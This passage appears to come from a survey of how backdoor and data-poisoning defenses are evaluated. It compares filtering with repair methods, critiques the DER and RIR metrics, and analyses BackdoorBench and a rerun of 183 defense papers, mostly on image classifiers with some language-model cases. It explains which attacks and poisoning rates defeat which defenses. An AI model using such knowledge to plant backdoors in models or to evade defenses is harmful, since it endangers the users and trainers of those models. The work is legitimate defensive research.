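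The detection scores vary just as much. *RPP* (2026) proposes a new filter and reruns several older ones, including Confusion Training by Qi and colleagues. Confusion Training trains a network on the suspect data and deliberately mislabeled clean images, so that the network can fit little except the backdoor. The table shows some of the results, with TPR first and FPR second. Adap-Patch is an attack designed to give poisoned and clean images similar representations.

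| Filter and attack | Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | *RPP* |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion Training, SIG | 100 / 0.3 | 92.0 / 19.6 |
| Activation Clustering, WaNet | 94.8 / 3.8 | 23.1 / 10.6 |
| Activation Clustering, Adap-Patch | 0 / 2.8 | 91.7 / 6.6 |

Taking a filter's score from one paper and a repair's score from another is therefore close to worthless. Within a single comparison, the evaluator should hold these things fixed:

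- The attack and the poisoned set, down to the individual images. As Wu and colleagues found, the choice of which images to poison affects the ASR at a poisoning rate of 1 percent.
- The architecture of the final model.
- The trusted clean data. If a repair method has 2,500 clean images, the filters should have them too, and the retrained model should be allowed to train on them.
- The training recipe, including the number of epochs and any random cropping or flipping of images. A recipe that happens to weaken the backdoor will make every filter look better, unless the undefended model uses it as well.
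- The effort spent on tuning each method.
- The random seeds, with several runs for each combination.

Whether a repair works can depend on how much clean data it uses. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, ordinary fine-tuning on 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data reduced the ASR of one attack, Input-Aware, to 10.4 percent, but with 5 percent of the data the ASR was 65.9 percent. Filters can also depend on clean data. When Qi and colleagues reduced the clean set for Confusion Training from 2,000 images to 250, the filter's FPR sometimes exceeded 20 percent.

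It is harder to give every defense equal tuning than equal data, because researchers know their own method best. The same 2023 paper introduces a repair called FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model while perturbing its weights. FT-SAM's most important setting was 2 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on the other two datasets, whereas the competing defenses ran with a benchmark's default settings. Abad and colleagues list bias in the choice of settings among the main gaps in the literature. Choosing settings by looking at the ASR is also a problem, because measuring it requires triggered test images, which a real defender doesn't have.

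A single run can be badly misleading. Across three runs of Activation Clustering against Blended on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues report an average ASR of 31.2 percent with a standard deviation of 41.3 points, so the filter must have worked in some runs and failed almost completely in at least one. The fine-tuning results for the Trojan attack in the FT-SAM paper look similarly unstable, with an ASR of 99.7 percent with 1 percent clean data, 35.5 percent with 5 percent, and 99.6 percent with 10 percent. Chance is the more likely explanation, since more clean data is unlikely to have brought the backdoor back.

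The evaluator also needs one rule for counting a successful attack. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. Most papers count every triggered input from outside the target class. Suppose there are 1,000 such inputs, and the model classifies 900 correctly without the trigger. With the trigger, it assigns 850 of those 900 to the target class, along with 60 of the other 100. The ASR is 91 percent under the usual rule and 94.4 percent under the stricter one. This gap is small, but it grows when the model is less accurate, and a damaging repair can greatly reduce accuracy.

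### What no protocol can equalize

Filters and repairs need different inputs. In the FT-SAM experiments, every defense received 5 percent clean data except Activation Clustering and ABL, which received the entire poisoned dataset and trained a model from scratch. If every method had the same inputs, either the filters couldn't run or the repairs would have data they don't use. Abad and colleagues tested each defense under its own assumptions, and state that their experiments therefore follow no single threat model.

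A retrained model starts from random weights and has never seen the images that the filter removed, while a repaired model starts from weights that contain the backdoor. Retraining therefore requires a full training run in addition to the filtering, whereas a repair may need only a few minutes of fine-tuning. An evaluator can report computing time alongside the other results, but can't equalize it without severely weakening one of the methods.

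Using the same architecture throughout also hides one of filtering's advantages. Qi and colleagues point out that a defender can clean a dataset with a small network and then train any model on it, including a larger and more accurate one. A repair only helps the model it is applied to, so a defender who will train several models on the same data gets more from filtering than a comparison of single models can show.

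### Robust accuracy, DER and RIR

A low ASR means that few triggered inputs get the attacker's label, but they may still get a wrong one. If a repaired model reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a yield sign, the attack has failed by the usual definition, but the car still doesn't stop. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct label. An input can't receive both the attacker's label and the correct one, so ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100 percent. With an ASR of 5 percent and a robust accuracy of 60 percent, the model gives the remaining 35 percent of triggered inputs other wrong labels.

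Evaluators who want to rank dozens of defenses often combine several measures into one score. The FT-SAM paper introduced the defense effectiveness rate (DER), and Wu and colleagues adopted it for BackdoorBench:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the undefended model's ASR minus the defended model's ASR, and ΔCA is the same difference for clean accuracy. ASR and clean accuracy are both fractions between 0 and 1. If the ASR falls from 1 to 0 with no loss of clean accuracy, DER is 1. The max terms count any rise in ASR or clean accuracy as zero, on the grounds that defenses rarely cause either.

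Wu and colleagues added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, −ΔRA) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2

ΔRA is the undefended model's robust accuracy minus the defended model's, so the minus sign makes an improvement positive.

### Testing DER on extreme cases

Some invented results for a ten-class dataset show what DER does with them:

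| Result of the defense | ASR | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 100% → 100% | 93% → 93% | 0.5 |
| Slight improvement | 100% → 85% | 93% → 93% | 0.575 |
| Ruined model | 100% → 0% | 93% → 10% | 0.585 |
| Some of the backdoor remains | 100% → 10% | 93% → 93% | 0.95 |
| Backdoor gone, accuracy damaged | 100% → 0% | 93% → 83% | 0.95 |

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for half a success. In the FT-SAM experiments, Neural Cleanse scored 0.5 against several attacks because it left the model unchanged, presumably because it detected no trigger to remove.

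A ruined model that labels every image "frog" has a clean accuracy of 10 percent and, provided frog isn't the target class, an ASR of zero. Its DER is higher than the DER of doing nothing or of a repair that slightly weakens the backdoor without reducing accuracy. In a real but milder case, ABL reduced clean accuracy from 84.5 to 48.1 percent against SIG and still had a DER of 0.81.

DER gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of clean accuracy, as the last two rows show. That weighting probably wouldn't suit both a hospital and a photo app. Neither could recover the two original figures from a score of 0.95.

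DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defense was applied. On Tiny-ImageNet, the version of BadNets that moves every class to the next one had an ASR of only 27.8 percent, so no defense could score above 0.64 against it. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.1 percent and scored 0.61. I-BAU scored 0.83 against Blended on the same dataset, even though it left an ASR of 26.3 percent. Averaging DER over many attacks therefore combines scores with different maximums.

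RIR works better on the frog program. Once the evaluator leaves out the target class, one in nine of the triggered images really is a frog, so robust accuracy rises from 0 to 11 percent. The resulting RIR is 0.14, far below the 0.5 for doing nothing. But RIR also has a ceiling, because robust accuracy will rarely exceed clean accuracy. With the clean accuracies that Wu and colleagues list for one architecture, even a perfect repair would score about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on Tiny-ImageNet. RIR therefore shouldn't be compared across datasets, and averaging it over them has the same problem as averaging DER over attacks.

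DER can be used to sort a long table, provided the table also gives the ASR and clean accuracy of both the undefended and the defended model. The table should also report robust accuracy for both models, with the spread over several runs. For filters, it should add TPR, FPR and the number of poisoned samples left in the data. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) defines clean accuracy, ASR, TPR and FPR for a single defense, so asking for both kinds of measure is not unusual. Clean accuracy can still hide a loss in one class, as it did for the speed-limit signs in *BadNets*, and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes it from the preservation of normal performance.

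### Released datasets and released models

Cui and colleagues argue that existing work mixes up different real-world situations, which makes settings ambiguous and comparisons unfair. In their account, an attacker can release a poisoned dataset, a general-purpose language model that users will adapt to their own tasks, or a model already trained for one task.

An attacker who releases a dataset doesn't know what model the victim will train and has to expect that people will inspect the data, so they have reason to poison few samples and keep the labels plausible. An attacker who releases a trained model never shows anyone the training data and can poison it as heavily as they like.

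The victims also act differently. In the RIPPLES attack, the attacker delivers a finished model. The attack had an ASR of 100 percent on short film reviews. When Cui and colleagues trained the model further on a larger, clean set of long reviews, as a user might, the ASR fell to 16.8 percent. The user's ordinary training worked as a repair, so the ASR of the released model greatly overstated the danger to that user.

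The defense experiments in the same paper also support the objection, because a ranking of detectors used to filter training data would be wrong for the same detectors used to screen inputs to a running model. STRIP is an input-screening detector that Cui and colleagues also adapted to filter training data. Against an attack that inserts a fixed sentence, the ASR was 28.6 percent with STRIP as a filter and 97.5 percent with STRIP as a screen. RAP, another detector, did better as a screen against the attack that rewrites syntax, with an ASR of 31.6 percent compared with 93.4 percent as a filter.

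A table that lists Spectral Signatures, a filtering defense, alongside I-BAU, a repair defense, may be comparing defenses for two different people, a trainer with suspect data and a user with a downloaded model. Which defense scores better makes no practical difference to either of them.

The best reply is to limit the direct comparison to a defender who holds both the data and the model. Both defenses then face the same attacker, one who could alter the data but not the training. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' argument, since they object to mixing situations rather than to common measures. They recommend scoring all defenses by the change in ASR and clean accuracy, and adding detection measures for methods that detect poison.

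Cases where the defender can only filter or only repair belong in separate tables. For a downloaded model, the evaluator can compare repairs with each other, and should include attacks in which the attacker ran the training. For a closed training service, the evaluator can compare filters by retraining a model on the filtered data as a stand-in for the service's model.

Separating the cases can change the ranking. The FT-SAM paper tests ABL, which needs the poisoned data, and I-BAU, which needs the model, against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The average ASR over all ten is 23.4 percent after ABL and 5.7 percent after I-BAU. But Wu and colleagues classify three of the ten, Input-Aware, Trojan and WaNet, as requiring control of the training process. Without those three, the averages are 6.0 percent for ABL and 6.7 percent for I-BAU, so ABL's higher ASR came entirely from attacks outside the shared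 case. ABL still harmed the models much more, with an average clean accuracy of 67 percent on the remaining seven attacks, compared with 87 percent after I-BAU.

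## Benchmarks that run many attacks against many defenses

Researchers who propose a defense usually compare it with a few older ones, on attacks and settings they picked themselves. A benchmark limits that choice by running every method on the same poisoned data, with the same architectures and measures.

*TrojanZoo* (2020) introduced an early benchmark with 8 attacks and 14 defenses. Its developers call it the first platform dedicated to assessing backdoor attacks and defenses in a unified way. They studied how a trigger's size and transparency affect an attack, and how much usefulness a model loses when a defense removes its backdoor. Yu (2024), who works on a later benchmark, considers TrojanZoo hard to extend to new kinds of data. BackdoorBench is larger and systematically varies the poisoning rate, which matters a great deal when comparing filters with repairs.

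### The versions of BackdoorBench

In the 2022 version, Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defenses on four image datasets, five architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 percent. Four of the attacks are BadNets, Blended, SIG and WaNet. The others are:

- LC, the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack like SIG.
- LF, which adds a smooth pattern without the sharp edges that give many triggers away.
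- SSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a slightly different trigger in each image.
- Input-aware, in which the attacker trains a trigger generator alongside the model, so that every image gets its own trigger.

The 2022 total of 8,000 runs includes 800 with no defense. For the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues used 12 attacks, 16 defenses and four architectures, including two more modern ones, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. They report 11,492 of the 15,360 combinations in the full grid. Some of the missing combinations are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack can't poison 5 percent of CIFAR-100, because each class makes up only 1 percent of the data.

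| Version | Attacks in the code | Defenses in the code | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 9 | 8,000 |
| January 2024 | 16 | 27 | 11,492 |
| July 2024 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
| Journal version, August 2025 | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |

BackdoorBench's code has grown faster than its results. Wu and colleagues gave the figure of 11,492 in January 2024 and again 19 months later in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, although they had added attacks, defenses and analysis tools by then. In November 2025 the front page of the code repository listed 16 attacks and 28 defenses, fewer than the journal article, and its latest notice was about a repaired download link for the backdoored models. The defenses whose results Wu and colleagues discuss individually all date from 2022 or earlier, so BackdoorBench provides little evidence about newer methods.

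They also left out some older methods on purpose. A method had to be easy to implement and reproduce, which excluded defenses with many steps and settings.

### One attack followed through the pipeline

Take BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. The model is PreAct-ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, give the settings for each step:

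1. The attack script puts a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and labels them all "airplane".
2. It trains the network on the whole set for 100 epochs, then saves the model and the poisoned data.
3. To test fine-tuning, a defense script loads the saved model and trains it for another 100 epochs on trusted clean data. This is 5 percent of the training set, or 2,500 images.
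4. To test a filter, another script uses the saved model to find suspicious images, deletes them, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.
5. The evaluation module measures every resulting model on the same clean and triggered test images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 88.7% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 91.2% | 4.5% | 88.2% |
| Activation Clustering, then retraining | 90.3% | 75.6% | 23.6% |
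| Spectral Signatures, then retraining | 91.2% | 69.4% | 29.2% |

Fine-tuning easily beats Spectral Signatures on this attack, with a DER of 0.91 compared with 0.59. But fine-tuning does much worse on most of the other attacks, and the filters do even worse than fine-tuning on those.

### What happens as the poisoning rate rises

An undefended model learns a backdoor more reliably when more of its training samples are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets was 1.2 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, 50 percent at 0.5 percent, 75 percent at 1 percent and 95 percent at 10 percent. Wu and colleagues asked whether this pattern still holds after a defense.

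With defenses that filter samples, the attack success rate (ASR) mostly rises with the poisoning rate. This is true of Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, and also of three methods that combine filtering with a changed training procedure (D-BR, D-ST and DBD). With repairs based on fine-tuning (plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse), the ASR first rises and then falls sharply as the poisoning rate increases. ANP and I-BAU work fairly well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks.

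The 2022 results show the pattern in numbers. These are averages over the eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, calculated from the published results:

| Defense | ASR at 5% poison | ASR at 10% poison | Clean accuracy at 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 91.7% | 94.9% | 90.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 90.4% | 94.2% | 91.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.7% | 35.4% | 92.8% |
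| NAD | 78.6% | 34.0% | 92.7% |
| ANP | 3.0% | 1.4% | 87.3% |
| ABL | 48.2% | 11.4% | 68.5% |

At these rates, the two filters lower ASR by only about two to four points compared with the undefended model. ANP nearly eliminates the backdoors but lowers clean accuracy by more than five points.

Wu and colleagues reran the experiment with five random seeds and found the same trends. Results varied more between seeds for ABL at low poisoning rates and for Neural Cleanse, which removes a backdoor only if its first step detects one.

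### Why the filters fail at high rates

Wu and colleagues suggest that a filter is likely to miss more poisoned samples when there are more of them. This is plausible, but they don't support it with counts of missed samples.

The benchmark's settings may explain at least as much. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the airplane class contains 2,500 poisoned images and about 5,000 real airplanes, so a third of the class is poisoned. At 10 percent, half of it is. Activation Clustering, as the benchmark uses it, treats the smaller of two clusters as the poisoned one. When the poisoned and real groups are about equal in size, that rule does little better than chance.

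For Spectral Signatures, BackdoorBench uses a fixed cutoff instead of an upper bound on the amount of poison. The cutoff is listed as the 85th percentile, which presumably means that the filter deletes the top-scoring 15 percent of each class. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, that is about 1,100 of the images labeled "airplane". Even if the filter ranked every poisoned image above every clean one, it would leave about 1,400 poisoned images in the data. At a rate of 1 percent, the cutoff is large enough to remove all 500 poisoned images.

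The curves show that a filter with a fixed deletion limit fails when the attacker poisons more examples than the limit allows it to delete. They don't show that filters generally fail, since Spectral Signatures worked on the same dataset for Tran and colleagues, who matched the limit to the amount of poison. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate could easily set the limit too low.

### Why fine-tuning improves at high rates

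To study fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues compared the LC attack at poisoning rates of 5 and 10 percent. They measured how much fine-tuning changed each neuron's average activation on poisoned images, and found a much larger change at 10 percent. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model's accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning was 99 percent at the lower rate and 92 percent at the higher one.

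They infer from this that a model trained on a moderate amount of poison already fits the clean data, so fine-tuning has little to correct. A model trained on a lot of poison fits the clean data less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more and disturbs the backdoor. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't establish the cause, because nobody varied the quality of the fit while holding the poisoning rate constant.

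LC is also a poor example. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up exactly 10 percent of the training set, or 5,000 images, so a clean-label attack that poisons 10 percent of the data has to put its trigger on every airplane. The model therefore trains on no clean airplanes, and its clean accuracy falls from 93.3 to 84.6 percent, about what a ten-class model would lose by failing on one class entirely. The drop from 99 to 92 percent on the fine-tuning images probably has much the same cause. Fine-tuning then supplies the missing clean airplanes, and clean accuracy recovers to 90.8 percent while the ASR collapses.

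The full results for fine-tuning suggest that this accounts for a good part of the sharp fall:

| Attack | ASR after fine-tuning, 5% poison | ASR after fine-tuning, 10% poison | Undefended clean accuracy, 5% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC (clean-label) | 96.3% | 11.3% | 93.3% → 84.6% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 96.4% | 2.4% | 93.6% → 84.5% |
| Input-aware | 89.3% | 1.7% | 91.5% → 90.7% |
| WaNet | 31.3% | 17.1% | 91.8% → 91.3% |
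| LF | 93.6% | 78.4% | 93.4% → 93.2% |
| SSBA | 87.5% | 74.8% | 93.3% → 92.9% |
| Blended | 98.8% | 96.1% | 93.7% → 93.5% |
| BadNets | 4.5% | 1.5% | 92.6% → 91.3% |

The ASR fell by more than 80 points for only three attacks. Two are the clean-label attacks that poisoned every image in their target class. The third is Input-aware, in which the attacker controls training, and the missing-class explanation doesn't apply to it. For the attacks that combine altered images with false labels and don't interfere with training, the ASR fell by between 3 and 15 points. More poison seems to make fine-tuning work better, but a defender facing an ordinary dirty-label attack shouldn't expect a drop of more than 80 points.

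The pattern also depends on the architecture. When NAD was used against BadNets, the ASR kept rising on DenseNet-161 but rose and then fell on two of the other networks.

Wu and colleagues found that ANP pruned 328 neurons from models attacked with SIG at a poisoning rate of 5 percent and 466 at 10 percent. This supports their idea that a stronger backdoor makes the responsible neurons easier to find, although at 10 percent SIG had also poisoned every image in its target class. After CLP, a pruning method that needs no data, the ASR rises with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor may spread over more neurons than CLP can prune without harming the model.

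They conclude that heavier poisoning generally makes poisoned and clean samples differ more, which a defense can exploit. An attacker would then do better with less poison, provided it still plants the backdoor. Whether it does depends on more than the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, BadNets reached an ASR of 76 percent in a small test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images, compared with 1.2 percent on CIFAR-10. That rate amounts to more than a thousand poisoned images on ImageNet and 50 on CIFAR-10.

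### ABL isolates the wrong images

ABL is the clearest example of a defense that needs heavy poisoning to work. On CIFAR-10 it isolates 500 low-loss images to unlearn later. Wu and colleagues found that under the LC attack, none of these images was poisoned at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, but all of them were at 10 percent.

At the 5 percent poisoning rate, a random selection of 500 images would have contained about 25 poisoned ones, so ABL did worse than chance. This is probably because LC makes its images hard to recognize, which would keep their loss high in the early epochs. ABL then unlearned 500 clean images. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3 to 75.9 percent, and the attack success rate stayed at 99.4 percent, whereas it was zero at the 10 percent poisoning rate.

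This is better evidence than the fine-tuning example because Wu and colleagues inspected the step that the explanation refers to. The reversal also occurs in attacks that don't use up all the samples in a class. When the poisoning rate rose from 5 to 10 percent, the ASR after ABL fell from 98.0 to 0.2 percent for LF and from 95.2 percent to zero for WaNet, but stayed above 90 percent for Input-aware.

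Other measurements fit the same account. Wu and colleagues counted how often the network classified a training image correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. These reversals were often more common for poisoned images than for clean ones at poisoning rates of 0.1 and 0.5 percent, and often less common at 5 and 10 percent. In the 2024 experiments, the loss on BadNets images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, even though the network eventually learned the backdoor well. The researchers think the random cropping and flipping used in training disrupts such a small patch. ABL assumes that a network learns poisoned images first, which is often false at low poisoning rates.

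### Blended and Tiny ImageNet

Most defenses have a high DER against BadNets but a low one against Blended on all four datasets. In the 2022 results for CIFAR-10 at a 5 percent poisoning rate, Blended's ASR was 98.8 percent after fine-tuning, 98.9 percent after Activation Clustering and 99.4 percent after Spectral Signatures. ANP reduced it to 12 percent. ABL reduced it to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7 to 65.8 percent. Blended dates from 2017 and doesn't require the attacker to control training, so BadNets alone is a very easy test of a defense.

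The DER of most defenses drops considerably on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test defenses on larger datasets. The reason for the drop is unclear. A 5 percent sample contains only 25 clean images per class on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10, which would make fine-tuning harder. But a 5 percent sample of CIFAR-100 also contains 25 per class, and the scores there didn't fall in the same way.

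The number of classes has a clearer effect on robust accuracy. The share of triggered images that got a wrong label other than the attacker's was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and grew with the number of classes through the German traffic signs and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10 this share can be large. Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR of LC at the 10 percent rate to 0.4 percent, which by itself would suggest a near-perfect repair, but the model classified only 13 percent of the triggered images correctly and gave 86 percent some other wrong label.

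### Settings that decide the result

BackdoorBench uses the settings recommended in the original papers, where they exist, rather than tuning each method separately. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues look for values that roughly reproduce the original results and keep those values for every other dataset, model and poisoning rate. They argue that a thorough search would take too many resources and give misleading results, since a real defender has no rule for finding the best values. By this reasoning, a method that needs careful tuning deserves a lower score.

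Pruning methods suffer most from this. ANP, CLP and EP, another pruning method, all depend strongly on how much the defender prunes. For ANP, Wu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 against BadNets:

| ANP threshold | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / ASR | Traffic signs: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.3% / 95.0% | 97.6% / 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 86.9% / 8.1% | 97.6% / 16.5% |
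| 0.3 | 87.5% / 2.9% | 96.7% / 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 85.4% / 1.2% | 96.7% / 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% / 0.1% | 93.4% / 0.0% |

A threshold of 0.6 lowers clean accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 on the traffic signs. The defender can't see the ASR, so they can't tell from the available data that 0.3 is the sensible choice. Wu and colleagues didn't test ANP on VGG-19 without batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's activations, because ANP doesn't suit networks that lack this layer.

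If NAD's student model imitates its teacher too strongly, clean accuracy drops badly, and if it imitates too weakly, the Blended backdoor survives. The results of ABL and I-BAU changed little with their settings in the 2024 tests. In the 2022 tests, however, raising ABL's loss threshold γ from 0.9 to 1.3 against a single-pixel BadNets trigger produced a model that put every image in the attacker's target class.

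Settings probably also explain the poor results on vision transformers. At a 10 percent poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets from 94 to 9 percent, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 95 to 42 percent. Wu and colleagues used the same settings as for the other networks. They conclude that transformers need specially designed defenses, but a gentler fine-tuning procedure would be the obvious first step.

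### Limits of the comparison between families

BackdoorBench's code includes five filters that its ASR curves leave out: SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, AGPD and a version of STRIP that screens training data. The only plain filters in the curves are Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, both from 2018, while the pruning and fine-tuning methods are from as late as 2022. The poor results for filters in BackdoorBench therefore come from two old filters, run with settings that don't suit the highest poisoning rates.

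The two families also use different resources. Fine-tuning and retraining both run for 100 epochs, but fine-tuning uses 2,500 images and retraining uses nearly 50,000, almost 20 times as many. However, fine-tuning is given 2,500 trusted images, while Spectral Signatures is given none. The benchmark doesn't test filtering with the same trusted images or fine-tuning without them.

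## A survey of 183 defense papers and a rerun of their methods

BackdoorBench's full tests cover only two old filters, and the largest dataset they use is Tiny ImageNet. Abad and colleagues tested newer methods, including Meta-Sift, on datasets as large as ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. They also read 183 papers on backdoor defenses and recorded how the researchers tested each method.

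### What the papers tested

The survey covers papers published from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, and leaves out journals. Abad and colleagues added two papers from elsewhere, on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because many researchers use those methods as baselines.

| What the survey counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The defense acts after training | Nearly 60% |
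| The defense acts during training | 33% |
| The defense acts before training, or combines two stages | Under 5% |
| The paper comes with source code | About 80% |
| The paper considers an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack around it | About 58% |
| The paper uses ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| The paper reports running time | About 5% |

A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three kinds of network and at most five attacks, and compares its method with five or six older ones. BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks. Abad and colleagues date SIG, the newest of the five most common, to 2021, but Barni and colleagues published it in 2019.

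The survey reports in its introduction that over 73 percent of defenses are tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits), both small datasets, but in its conclusion that 73 percent are tested *only* on those two. The first version is more likely to be right, since most papers use three datasets.

Many papers also omit clean accuracy, so a reader can't tell a good repair from one that ruined the model. At AI conferences, about 65 percent of papers report ASR but only 48 percent report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures are about 80 and 39 percent. Most papers don't discuss how the defense affects a model with no backdoor.

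### More papers on repair than on filtering

About 110 of the 183 papers (60 percent) are on defenses that act after training. At most nine propose a defense that acts before training or combines stages. This suggests researchers have tested repair far more often than filtering, but these categories don't match filtering and repair well.

The post-training group includes BadExpert and Scale-Up, which screen the inputs to a running model but don't repair it. The in-training group includes Spectral Signatures, the data filter from Tran and colleagues. The survey's count is therefore too high for repairs and too low for filters. The real ratio of repairs to filters is probably still lopsided, but it must be well below twelve to one.

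Having more papers on repair than on filtering doesn't by itself make the evidence for repair stronger. If a hundred research groups develop repairs on CIFAR-10 and test them against BadNets, some of those repairs will do well there partly because their designers tuned them to that test. Fewer groups have worked on finding and fixing the weaknesses of filters.

Abad and colleagues argue that the focus on finished models neglects the earlier stages, where they say defenses are more effective. A count of papers can't show that defenses work better at those stages.

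One of the survey's counts does favor methods that work on a model's weights. Of the 20 defenses that researchers tried on several kinds of data, such as images and text, 14 (70 percent) work on the weights, compared with 44 percent of the 140 defenses tried on only one kind. Methods that change weights may be easier to move to new kinds of data than methods that look for odd pixels, but 14 defenses is a small number.

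### The rerun and its baselines

For their experiments, Abad and colleagues chose defenses with working public code, favoring recent ones and covering each stage of training. They count 16 defenses in one place and 15 in others. Their list has 15 rows, one with two methods, so 16 is probably correct. They used three of the 16 only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, which leaves 13 whose ASR and clean accuracy can be compared.

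They ran these on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with four architectures: ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They used poisoning rates of 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 percent, and also did runs with no poison. Every defense used the default settings in its official code. In all, 2,798 runs succeeded and took more than 170 days of computing time.

Four of the attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Narcissus. The fifth, AdvDoor, uses a single pattern designed to make a network misclassify almost any image. The table shows the ASR of each attack with no defense, averaged over the four architectures from the published results:

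| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 59.3% | 88.1% |
| WaNet | 77.5% | 43.2% | 53.5% |
| AdvDoor | 4.0% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.1% | 68.7% | 0.9% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100, so a low ASR against them on the other two datasets isn't evidence that a defense works. Narcissus failed on ImageNet-1K at least partly because a clean-label attack can poison only one class, about 0.1 percent of that dataset.

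The baselines aren't broken down by poisoning rate. When the ASR after a defense rises with the rate, part of the increase may come from the attack getting stronger.

### CIFAR-100

These are averages over attacks and architectures. Incompatibility Clustering is another filter, which Abad and colleagues list with Meta-Sift as a pre-training defense.

| Defense | ASR at 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy at 0.5% | ASR at 20% poison | Clean accuracy at 20% |
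|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures (filter) | 41.4% | 53.6% | 95.3% | 46.5% |
| Incompatibility Clustering (filter) | 55.9% | 69.2% | 95.1% | 63.9% |
| Meta-Sift (filter) | 8.3% | 12.6% | 68.3% | 9.1% |
| NAD (repair) | 32.0% | 65.1% | 25.0% | 62.1% |
| I-BAU (repair) | 24.6% | 39.4% | 26.2% | 38.2% |

Undefended models had an average ASR of about 74 percent and a clean accuracy of about 75 percent. As the attacker poisons more data, ASR rises steeply with the three filters but hardly changes with the two repairs. BackdoorBench found broadly the same contrast on CIFAR-10.

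NAD is the only one of the five that greatly reduces ASR at both rates and leaves a usable model. I-BAU has a similar ASR at the higher rate, but its clean accuracy is below 40 percent. Even with no attack, I-BAU's clean accuracy is 39.6 percent, compared with about 80 percent for undefended models. NAD's is 68.3 percent, so a defender who uses NAD on a clean model as a precaution loses more than 11 points of accuracy.

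As in BackdoorBench, much of the filters' decline is probably due to the large share of poison in the target class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. The attacker alters 250 images at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent and 10,000 at 20 percent. If all of these get the same false label, as is usual, poison makes up a third of the target class at the lower rate and about 95 percent at the higher one. At the higher rate, a filter that looks for a suspicious minority within each class will therefore find the clean images instead of the poison.

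The default cutoff of Spectral Signatures would make this worse. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gives it as the 85th percentile, the same fixed limit that BackdoorBench used. Even with a perfect ranking, this cutoff would leave 138 poisoned images in the data at the 0.5 percent rate and more than 8,400 at the 20 percent rate.

Meta-Sift has the same difficulty for a different reason. It picks equally many images from each class, so it has to find clean images even in a class that is almost entirely poison. When Zeng and colleagues tested it against attacks with a single target class, poison made up at most a third of that class. The rerun matches that share only at the 0.5 percent poisoning rate, where the ASR was 8.3 percent. The ASR rose to 22.7 percent at the 1 percent poisoning rate and 47.5 percent at the 5 percent rate.

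The 8.3 percent is still a poor basis for choosing Meta-Sift, because the model classified only 12.6 percent of clean images correctly. Its clean accuracy was the same with no attack, so poison wasn't the cause. Meta-Sift is meant to supply trusted data to other defenses. It can reliably select 5 percent of a dataset, which on CIFAR-100 would be 2,500 images, or 25 per class. If the final model trained on a selection of that size, its low accuracy is unsurprising. A fairer test would give the selected images to NAD or I-BAU.

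A poisoning rate of 20 percent is also extreme. Abad and colleagues found it in about a tenth of papers, while rates of 1 and 5 percent were the most common. At 1 percent, the ASR was 63.5 percent after Spectral Signatures, 33.2 percent after NAD and 24.6 percent after I-BAU. The repairs still did better, but by much less than at 20 percent.

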